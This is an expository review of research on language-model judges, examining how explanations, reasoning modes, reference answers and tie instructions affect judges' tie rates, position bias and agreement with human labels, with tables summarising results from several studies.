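Wang and colleagues also had their judges compare the answers directly. In the main test, the judge had to pick one answer, so only contradiction ties were possible. The smaller judges relied on the explanation in this test. The table gives accuracy when the evaluator averages the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict.

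| Judge | RewardBench, explanation | RewardBench, none | MT-Bench, explanation | MT-Bench, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Prometheus, a small model trained for judging, scored far below chance on MT-Bench when it gave no explanation, so it must have systematically favoured the worse answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once is harder for a model than scoring one, so reasoning helps a small judge more than the loss of spread hurts it. Having the judge score both answers in the same response, a much smaller step than explaining, was often enough. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way without an explanation.

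The explanation had a less desirable effect on position bias. The researchers measured how far each judge's preference shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answers swapped places. They averaged both the raw shifts and their squares, which give large shifts more weight.

For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the plain average was almost the same with an explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the squared average was more than twice as high with the explanation (0.083 against 0.037). GPT-4o's preference often moved a little without an explanation, whereas with one it usually did not change but occasionally flipped completely. Both judges in this analysis showed more severe bias with an explanation on both benchmarks, whichever response format they used.

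The two averages for GPT-4o also give a rough estimate of how often it reversed its verdict. If every movement is either 0 (no change) or 1 (a complete reversal), the two averages are equal, because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. With the explanation, the averages are nearly equal, so GPT-4o reversed its verdict on roughly 8% of RewardBench pairs.

Severe position bias doesn't necessarily produce more contradiction ties, because the swap rule ignores the strength of each preference. Swapping the order of the responses can lower the judge's probability of preferring one of them from 0.95 to 0.60 without producing a tie, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 produces one. When the judge explains its reasoning before the verdict, a contradiction tie is more likely to combine two firm, opposite verdicts, so the evaluator can learn less from the strength of the preferences.

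For Llama, the published accuracies show that the explanation reduced contradiction ties on at least one group of questions. The swap rule and averaging can differ only on pairs where the two orders conflict. On such a pair, the swap rule earns half a point and averaging earns at most one, so the contradiction rate is at least twice the difference in accuracy.

When Llama judged RewardBench's ordinary chat questions without giving an explanation, its accuracy was 65.2% under the swap rule and 93.0% with averaging. It must therefore have given contradictory verdicts on at least 56% of pairs, which random errors alone can't explain. With an explanation, its accuracy under the swap rule was 76.7%. That is 23.3 points below a perfect score, and a tie earns half credit, so at most 47% of pairs were ties.

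Explanations don't fix position bias in every small judge. By the same calculation, Prometheus still gave contradictory verdicts on at least 70% of those chat pairs after writing explanations.

Wang and colleagues got these results with one prompt for each setting, which they didn't try to optimise. They also tested a version with a tie option but didn't report how often the judges chose it, so their published results don't show how an explanation changes the rate of declared ties.

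### Fifteen ways to prompt a judge

A study that tests only one prompt might have picked a bad one. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways of prompting on 25 open models in *REIFE*, using four sets of pairs with human labels. They showed each pair in both orders and forbade ties, so they measured accuracy and the agreement between the two orders rather than tie rates.

The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when verdicts agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always match. Each disagreement would count as a contradiction tie under the swap rule. If a judge's verdicts split about evenly between the two answers, the contradiction rate is roughly (1 − alpha)/2. The last column below shows this estimate.

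| What the judge does | Accuracy | Agreement between orders | Estimated contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only a verdict | 66.2% | 0.46 | 27% |
| Explains first | 65.6% | 0.42 | 29% |
| Explains nine times and takes a majority vote | 66.2% | 0.45 | 27% |
| Writes its own answer, then compares | 67.1% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Analyses each answer alone, then compares | 67.9% | 0.55 | 23% |
| Debates in several roles for one round | 62.4% | 0.31 | 35% |
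| Sees its verdicts from both orders and resolves any conflict | 66.8% | 0.87 | 7% |

Explaining before giving a verdict made the judges slightly less accurate and less consistent on average. Taking the majority verdict over nine explanations almost exactly cancelled both effects, as we would expect if a single explanation adds random variation to the verdict.

Changes in consistency often came without similar changes in accuracy. Judges that wrote their own answer first became more accurate but contradicted themselves slightly more. Judges that could see and resolve their own conflicting verdicts contradicted themselves about a quarter as often, but their accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. They had mostly replaced contradictions with consistent verdicts that were correct about as often, so the tie rate alone would have made the improvement look much larger than it was.

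How a prompt organises the reasoning matters more than whether it asks for any. Analysing each answer separately before comparing them gave the best average accuracy and reduced contradictions. Most of this benefit went to weaker models. When Liu and colleagues matched every method with the model that suited it best, this one ranked only seventh.

Solving the question first can also reduce accuracy. The Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer and then correct the candidates' mistakes. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, it raised average accuracy on MT-Bench pairs from 70.7% to 72.1%, but lowered it from 53.5% to 46.2% on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The prompt also instructs the judge to consider creativity and missing information, so writing its own answer may not have caused the drop.

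### Models trained to reason

The 25 models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models that can reason at length or answer directly. The prompt was the same in both modes and required a choice between A and B, so again the models declared no ties.

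The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 79% accuracy on RewardBench without reasoning and 90% with it, for less than twice the computation. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, reasoning reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses from 16.6% to 8.7%, averaged over the four categories. Under the swap rule, those shares would be the model's contradiction tie rates.

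| Category | Contradictions, reasoning off | Contradictions, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 4.8% | 4.8% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 27.2% | 20.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and programming | 23.6% | 3.6% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Here fewer ties meant better judging. Accuracy counts both orders, so we can again separate contradictions from pairs on which the judge picked the worse answer both times. Those consistent errors fell from about 26% of pairs to 11% on difficult chat questions, and from about 11% to 2% on mathematics and programming. By contrast, Llama's short explanations on RewardBench replaced ties mostly with wrong wins.

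Reasoning helped most on questions where a judge can check the answer by working through it. On mathematics and programming, 16.6% of the verdicts were right only with reasoning and 1.7% were right only without it. On ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning changed some verdicts there but improved accuracy only slightly.

Size still limits what reasoning can do. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, judged only 46.6% of the difficult chat pairs correctly, even with reasoning on, which is worse than guessing. Larger reasoning models don't always beat ordinary ones either. When Liu and colleagues gave proprietary models the prompt that asks only for a verdict, the reasoning model o1-mini led on the misleading pairs with 88.6%, against 84.5% for GPT-4o. Averaged over all four sets, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 85.7% to 85.3%.

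Reasoning models may also need guidance on how to reason. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compared model grades with human grades on competition mathematics. Unconstrained reasoning often made the model grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. Structured reasoning often improved agreement, most strongly in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether structured reasoning also produced fewer equal grades.

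None of these studies counted declared ties with and without reasoning, which could raise or lower the tie rate. A judge that works through two answers may find a mistake that makes one worse, or may find that they differ only in style. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' artificial task with conflicting criteria, where the rule required judges not to pick a winner. Judges picked one less often with reasoning turned on.

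## How a reference answer changes ties

A judge that reasons before its verdict still has to solve the question itself. A reference answer removes most of that work. In the earlier question about arranging seven numbers around a circle, a judge given a reference ending in 56 only has to check that one solution ends in 56 and the other in 8, without counting any arrangements.

That should break a false tie, but a reference can also create ties. If both solutions end in 56, a judge without a reference may treat one as wrong, while one with a reference can confirm that both are right. If the solutions end in 8 and 42, both are wrong, and a judge that scores only correctness should again call a tie. So the effect on the tie rate depends partly on how often exactly one answer is right.

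### Correct ties on questions with one right answer

Suppose model X answers 80% of a test's questions correctly and model Y answers 70%, and that one model's success on a question is independent of the other's. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A perfect judge of correctness therefore ties on 62% of questions, picks X on 24% and picks Y on 14%. A judge that tied less often would be picking winners on some questions where both answers are right or both are wrong.

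The 62% depends on the models and the questions, not the judge. Two models that are right 20% and 30% of the time also tie 62% of the time, but most of those ties are between two wrong answers.

Real accuracies give similar results. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people grade several models' answers. On mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 85%. On a new set of finance questions, the figures were 68% and 46%. If the two models' successes were independent, a perfect judge comparing them would declare a tie on about 68% of the first set and 49% of the second.

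The independence assumption seldom holds, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. If X has 80% accuracy and Y has 70%, the correct tie rate could be as high as 90%, if Y succeeds only where X does, or as low as 50%, if they never fail on the same question.

The random choices models make while writing can affect ties. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions from Chatbot Arena, using a judge that could declare ties. One compressed version tied with the others 11–24% more often when the versions shared the same source of randomness than when each version's randomness was independent.

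An imperfect judge may call ties less often than a perfect one. Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong, makes errors independently, and calls a tie when both marks match. The next table shows its tie rates for the models with 80% and 70% accuracy.

| Chance of marking an answer correctly | Ties when exactly one answer is right | Ties when both are right or both wrong | Overall tie rate |
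|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 62% |

If a reference raised this judge's marking accuracy from 75% to 90%, false ties on known-gap pairs would fall by half, but the overall tie rate would rise from 53% to 58%. Someone who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the reference made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

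All this applies only when correctness is the sole criterion. If the prompt asks for the more helpful answer, the judge can have good reason to pick a winner even when both solutions are correct or both are wrong. One correct solution may be much easier to follow than the other, and one wrong solution may contain a single slip while the other is nonsense.

### The MT-Bench mathematics test

Zheng and colleagues proposed reference-guided judging in 2023 because GPT-4 was accepting wrong answers to simple mathematics questions. It could solve some of these questions when asked separately, but mistakes in the candidates' answers misled it.

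"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, which gave 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when it had to solve the question first, and 3 times when it was given a reference answer.

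GPT-4 had written the references itself, so they gave it no outside knowledge. But it had written them in separate requests that didn't include the candidates' answers, which prevented it from repeating the candidates' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that it often repeated those mistakes with the solve-first prompt, which makes it produce a solution with the candidates' answers in view.

The drop from 14 failures to 3 is hard to attribute to chance, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The test also didn't count ties separately. A judge that accepts a wrong answer might call a tie or pick that answer as the winner, and the failure count includes both.

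Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a sign error, the reference gives an area of 0 and wrongly places the three points on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would reject the right answer.

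### When the judge can't answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues studied whether a model can grade answers to a question it can't answer itself. They corrected the faulty MT-Bench references and added 160 finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators with degrees in finance graded each answer.

The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, then built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. These are all known-gap pairs, so a tie is never the correct verdict.

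Five of the models then served as judges. A judge could reason before picking the more correct answer, and its verdict was the majority choice from five attempts. The researchers applied the swap rule and gave the judge no reference, a reference it had written itself, or one written by a person.

The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa. "Right" covers questions the judge had answered correctly when it was a candidate, and "wrong" covers the rest.

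| Judge | Right, no reference | Right, own reference | Right, human reference | Wrong, no reference | Wrong, own reference | Wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
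| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Their own reference answers helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly, as in the MT-Bench test with GPT-4. On questions they had answered incorrectly, agreement was already low, and their own references lowered it further. Those drops are small compared with the margins of error and mostly disappeared when the judges graded answers one at a time, so it's safer to conclude only that the references didn't help on these questions.

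Across all pairs, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.64 with its own reference, but these overall figures don't show that the gain came from questions it could already answer. With a human reference, its agreement reached 0.85.

A good reference can make up for a weaker judge when the task is to grade single answers. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. In pairwise comparisons, however, GPT-4o led 0.64 to 0.56.

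These figures measure agreement. Krumdick and colleagues don't report how many verdicts were ties, so the improvements could come from fewer ties, fewer wrong wins or both.

Comparisons between questions a judge can and can't answer also need care. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of "correct" marks that were right with the share of correct answers the judge recognised. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on the rest.

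But Lin and colleagues traced much of the gap to the answers being judged. All eleven judges were too lenient, and the share of answers they marked correct was 11–22 percentage points above the true share. A lenient judge does well when most answers are right, and the questions a judge can answer tend to be ones other models can answer too.

This objection is weaker for the pairs in *No Free Labels*, since each contains exactly one correct answer and leniency doesn't help a judge choose between the two answers. With a human reference, GPT-4o judged almost as well on the questions it had got wrong as on the others. This suggests that it struggled without one mainly because it didn't know the solution, rather than because wrong answers to hard questions are harder to spot.

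Lin and colleagues also gave judges their own answers as references. With these references, the correlation between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge rose by 0.35 on average. This fits the pattern in the table, where a judge's own reference helped mainly when the judge could answer the question.

### When the reference is wrong

Human references might work better because people wrote them, or because they are more often correct. To separate these explanations, Krumdick and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and compared several kinds of reference. Agreement was 0.69 when the judge was given human references and 0.61 when it was given GPT-4o's own verified answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So it may be enough for a person to check a model's answer, which takes less work than writing a new one.

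People also edited the correct references to change the final answer while keeping the style. With these wrong references, agreement fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference. A randomly chosen reference from another question did not lower agreement, which was 0.50. A judge can apparently ignore irrelevant text but is misled by a plausible wrong solution.

When judges graded single answers against a wrong reference, they rejected many correct answers and seldom accepted incorrect ones. An evaluator who used these grades to compare two answers would get false ties, because the right and the wrong answer would both count as incorrect.

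In a direct comparison, a wrong reference could instead remove a tie. If the reference for the circle question ended in 8, a judge that relied on it would pick the wrong solution in both orders. The evaluator would record a win for that solution, and the mistake would not show up in the tie rate.

Judges don't always follow the reference, even when the prompt states that it is always correct. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, one wrong reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct answer. The study found several such cases with GPT-4o but none with the other judges.

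Another risk of having a judge write its own reference is that it may repeat a mistake from its answer, and comparing the two won't reveal that mistake. On average, judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than incorrect answers written by others. The difference was especially large when they had no reference or used their own, and human references reduced it.

### Resemblance and quality on open-ended tasks

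When a question has no single right answer, a reference is only one example of a good response. Suppose a user asks for a poem about tacos and the reference rhymes. If two poems are equally good but only one rhymes, the correct verdict is a tie, but the judge may choose the rhymed poem because it looks more like the reference.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested human-written references on 11 kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarising and writing poems. People who hadn't seen the references judged 1,752 pairs of answers, with four judgments per pair. The table shows how often each of two judges agreed with the majority of three annotators, for seven of the tasks and overall.

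| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | Llama 3.1 70B, reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| Free writing | 64.1% | 70.3% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Summarising | 68.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
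| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| All 11 tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

The overall gains are small. References helped both judges on questions about a given text, where answers are fairly easy to check. On other tasks, the results didn't consistently depend on whether the task was closed or open-ended. Llama improved on free writing, where resemblance to the reference seems most likely to mislead, and got worse on fact checking, where a trusted answer ought to help.

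The annotators agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time, so there was little room for large gains. They declared ties 4.9% of the time. The judges could also declare ties in this test, but Lyu and colleagues report only the judges' agreement, not their tie rates.

When Lyu and colleagues had the judges compare human answers directly with models' answers, all of the judges strongly preferred the models' answers. Yet human references improved the judges' agreement with people more than references from GPT-4 Turbo did. Lyu and colleagues suspect that judges like the style of model-written text and overlook other qualities, such as correctness, when comparing it with human writing.

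Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested resemblance more directly. Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five human-labelled datasets, with GPT-4o's answers as references. The judges had to pick a winner, and the researchers averaged accuracy over both orders of each pair. Accuracy was 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, and 77.7% with a prompt to pick the answer closer to the reference. It was 79.1% with a prompt to use the reference for checking facts and as an example of a good response, while still judging how well each answer followed the instruction.

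Resemblance to the reference was therefore a good guide on these datasets, probably because GPT-4o's answers were usually good. It should work less well when a candidate is better than the reference, since the judge may penalise the features that make the candidate better.

The gain also depended on the dataset and the prompt. On MT-Bench, the best prompt without a reference reached 76.5% accuracy, and the best prompt with one reached 76.7%. Adding GPT-4o's answer to an older prompt, with little guidance on how to use it, raised average accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%.

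The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had a reference, on 81.4% of verdicts compared with 76.6% without one. Shi and colleagues see this as a benefit of a shared standard, but judges given the same reference may also repeat its mistakes.

Similar wording is a much poorer guide when one answer is right and the other wrong, because the two can share nearly every word and differ in the final number. Krumdick and colleagues used automatic measures of text similarity to pick whichever answer was closer to the human reference. The best measure reached a kappa of 0.38 on their pairs, while the weakest language model judge given the same references reached 0.50.

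Some small judges don't benefit from a reference. In HREF, the smallest Llama judge's agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8% with a reference. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3 models references from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64% to 57%.

With a reference answer, the study's 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60% to 70% on difficult chat and from 77% to 86% on mathematics and programming. The same model did even better on both when it reasoned at length without a reference, but on safety questions it scored 88% that way and 90% with a reference. The study doesn't give tie counts for either method.

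### The closest evidence on ties

None of these studies reports tie rates with and without a reference on the same pairs. The closest measurement is from Liu and colleagues, who recorded how often a judge's verdicts agreed when the two responses were swapped. They did this for 15 ways of prompting, one of which included a reference answer from GPT-4o.

That reference raised average accuracy from 66.2% with the verdict-only prompt to 67.7%, but Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.46 to 0.43, much as it did when judges wrote their own answer first. The lower alpha may reflect slightly more contradiction ties, but alpha does not measure the tie rate.

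The effect of GPT-4o's reference differed between datasets. On the deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 58.0% and agreement between the two orders stayed at 0.47. On pairs of summaries, accuracy stayed at 66.0% while agreement fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A summary can be good in many ways, so one good example doesn't show which of two others is better.

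## How instructions about ties and criteria change them

Instructions limit the verdicts a judge can return and set which differences should count, but unlike a reference answer, they give it no information about the question. Changing a sentence or two in the instructions can turn a judge that never ties into one that ties on most pairs.

### Offering a tie or forcing a choice

In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model that reads images compare pairs of generated images that people had already judged. When the prompt offered a tie, the model declared one on 38–39% of the pairs where people saw a winner, and it picked the right winner on 54.9% of those pairs. When the prompt required it to choose a winner, it was right on 83.9%. Li and colleagues call this "laziness bias" and argue that the model uses ties to avoid difficult reasoning.

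The model had clearly detected a difference in many of the pairs it tied. It chose correctly on about three-quarters of them when it could no longer tie, assuming its other verdicts stayed the same. But a high tie threshold could produce the same result even if the model wasn't using ties to avoid reasoning. The earlier formulas give a resolution of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.70 from the rates with the tie option. Lowering the threshold to zero while keeping the resolution fixed would raise accuracy to about 79%, most of the way to the observed figure.

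Forcing a choice also raised the share of wrong picks from 6.5% to 16.1%. The accuracy figures leave out the pairs that people called ties. The model had agreed with people on 65.4% of those pairs, but without a tie option it can only produce contradiction ties on them.

Forced choices can also be unstable when a judge scores two answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average score gap on a ten-point scale was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and verdicts often flipped on many of the questions with tiny gaps. Guan and Du add that offering a tie may save tokens that a judge would otherwise use trying to separate two equal answers.

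Models don't always use a tie option sensibly. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026) tested small models on 54 pairs where a tie was correct and 204 where it wasn't. Qwen2.5 1.5B declared a tie on 69% of the pairs with a winner but on only 35% of the true ties. Gemma identified none of the true ties, although it was 96% accurate on direct questions with several equally good answers. These models were choosing recommendations rather than judging chatbot answers, but the results show that a tie rate can reflect how a model handles the tie option itself.

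### What the tie option says

The summary-judging prompt in *BayesJudge* tells the model to output C if the summaries are tied, but doesn't define a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to declare a tie if the answers are "of equal quality" or if it is "unable to decide" which is better.

A judge may be sure that two proofs are equally good, or it may not understand either one. It gives the same letter in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell which one applies. A prompt could offer a separate option for each, much as Pan and colleagues separated equality from conflicting criteria.

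Xu and colleagues compared prompts with and without this option. GPT-4-Turbo judged answers from three chatbots of similar strength, and the researchers recorded how often its preference stayed on the same side of 50% when the answers swapped places. They also counted non-transitive results, such as preferring X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z, both with and without treating preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

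| Prompt | Preferences unchanged by the swap | Non-transitive cases, near-even preferences as ties | Non-transitive cases, no such band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60% | 68 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, tie allowed | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, checklist, tie allowed | 58% | 193 | 139 |

They conclude that allowing ties increases both position bias and non-transitivity, because the judge may declare a tie instead of looking for subtle differences. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Their definition of consistency requires a preference to stay on the same side of 50% when the answers swap places, so a judge that declares a tie in both orders may count as inconsistent even though it gave the same verdict twice. Without the checklist, and with near-even preferences already counted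 as ties, the tie option slightly reduced the number of non-transitive cases, from 153 to 144.

Some non-transitivity is also normal for any judge with a tie threshold. Suppose three answers have qualities of 10, 10.6 and 11.2, and the judge names a winner only when the difference is at least 1. It ties the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first. Xu and colleagues would count this as non-transitive, even though the judge measured every difference exactly. Eleven of the fourteen non-transitive patterns they list include at least one tie.

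The checklist consisted of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each instruction. It didn't make the judge more consistent, whereas the checklists for web applications greatly improved agreement about ties among the people who used them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the automatic checklists were too coarse to capture small differences and may conflict with the criteria the judge uses in its own reasoning.

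### More grades of preference

A prompt can also ask how much better the winner is. Wang and colleagues compared prompts that offered two options (one for each answer), three options (with a tie added) and five options (a tie, plus "slightly" and "significantly" better for each answer). They averaged the model's probabilities over both orders of the answers before choosing a winner.

The number of options barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench. Without an explanation, it was 90.5% with two options, 90.4% with three and 89.5% with five. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 66.3% and then 58.5%, so the extra choices seem to have made the smaller model judge less accurately.

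Adding a tie option hurt Llama's accuracy much more when the evaluator used the written verdicts instead of the probabilities. When Llama also gave an explanation, the option cut its accuracy from 68.9% to 56.7% on RewardBench and from 76.2% to 57.5% on MT-Bench, even though a tie earned half a point. GPT-4o lost no more than 0.3 points on either benchmark. Averaging the probabilities limited Llama's losses to one or two points.

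Five options did have one advantage on MT-Bench, where human voters sometimes disagreed. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its averaged preference was closer to the average human vote with five options (a mean squared error of 0.087) than with two (0.101). On RewardBench, where every pair has a definite winner, the error was higher with five options (0.106) than with two (0.077).

### Telling a judge to ignore citations

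Instructions about criteria can change the tie rate even when the tie option stays the same. Systems that search for information often display their sources, and a judge may prefer an answer because it looks well sourced, even when the citations add nothing. An evaluator might therefore tell the judge to ignore them. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen tested whether judges that follow such instructions also start to ignore real differences.

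The benchmark TraceJudgeBench includes 200 equal-content pairs based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In one pair, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The correct verdict is a tie because both answers are yes and give the same evidence, although one repeats it in an added block of citations.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 tied on only 14.2% of these comparisons and chose the cited answer on the other 85.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on 48.8% and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 52.5%. A strict prompt raised all three tie rates to 100%, and on pairs like these, more ties mean better judging. The strict prompt also raised tie rates to at least 99.8% on 200 more natural pairs, most of which two annotators had both judged equivalent.

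When Zhao and colleagues padded an answer without adding citations, the three judges chose the unpadded version 92–99.8% of the time, so they weren't simply rewarding length. When the researchers added only the names of sources, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the names in 58.8% of comparisons.

To test whether the stricter instructions had a drawback, the researchers built 100 pairs with a moderate quality gap. In each pair, both answers are correct, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. In one pair, both answers say the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The answer without citations gives the evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains their link to the Black Seminoles, but the cited answer omits the link. Two annotators who didn't know which answer was meant to be better both preferred the fuller one on 91 of the 100 pairs, and both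 called the other nine ties.

Five judges compared every pair in both orders, using five prompts that all allowed ties.

| Prompt | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Plain | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good |
| Warning | Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited |
| Ignore display | Ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
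| Correctness first | Compare correctness first, then let more complete support or more specific reasoning break a tie, but not citation display |
| Strict | Choose a winner only if it is more correct; if the final answers are the same and correct, declare a tie even if the support or reasoning differs |

The next table gives the declared tie rates on the moderate-gap pairs.

| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Strict |
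|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

No judge picked the weaker answer in more than 2% of its verdicts under any prompt, so nearly every added tie replaced a pick of the fuller answer. The effect also differed greatly between judges. The correctness-first prompt barely changed GPT-5.5's tie rate but raised Gemma's from almost zero to more than half.

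### Ties that people share

Another 100 pairs were near the limit of what people could distinguish. The two answers in each pair had the same conclusion and main evidence, but the plain one was slightly more specific. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in only one pair, and at least one annotator called a tie on 96.

| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Strict |
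|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.2% | 78.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 80.5% | 93.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 70.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons, although that answer was less specific. A one-sentence warning reduced the rate to zero. Most of those verdicts became ties, which the annotators also usually chose.

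Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish three meanings of a declared tie. A tie is correct on equal-content pairs. On pairs near the human limit, it may be calibrated, meaning the judge is unsure where people are also unsure. On pairs where people agree that one answer is better, they call the tie "resolution-destroying" because it hides a real difference.

Agreement with people on the near-limit pairs is evidence that a judge is well calibrated, but Zhao and colleagues accept that it isn't proof. A judge that tied on every pair with matching final answers would also agree with people on nearly all the near-limit pairs.

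### Whether the judges lost resolution

The highest tie rates come from the strict prompt, and they are the weakest evidence that a judge has lost the ability to tell responses apart. This prompt calls for a tie whenever both final answers are the same and correct, which was true of every moderate-gap pair. GPT-5.5's 98% tie rate therefore shows that it followed the instruction. Gemma's 48% shows that it did not follow the instruction about half the time, yet it would rank first if a low tie rate were taken as a sign of skill. Zhao and colleagues treat this prompt as a stress test and don't recommend it for ordinary use.

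The correctness-first prompt gives much better evidence, because it lets a judge choose between two correct answers by which has more complete support. Claude's 28.5% and Gemma's 57% are ties that the instructions did not require. A judge might have thought that the missing step was unnecessary, or that the evidence was part of the display it had to ignore, but in both cases it discarded a difference that people thought mattered.

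Few of these verdicts fell on the nine pairs that annotators had called ties. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and DeepSeek did so on 33, but each model's ties included only about five of those nine. Choosing 42 pairs at random would include nearly four of the nine, so Claude was hardly better than chance at finding them.

These ties don't show that the judges could no longer see the differences. Claude gave 57 tie verdicts on its 42 tied pairs, so 27 of the pairs tied in one order only. It never picked the weaker answer with this prompt, so it chose the fuller one in the other order. It also chose the fuller answer every time with the plain prompt. The new prompt probably changed Claude's tie threshold or the differences it counted, while its resolution stayed much the same. The formulas can't check this, because they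 give an infinite resolution when there are no wrong wins.

The verdicts had still become less informative. Even if the judge had noticed real improvements in how answers are supported, someone using its verdicts to compare two systems would see fewer of those improvements.

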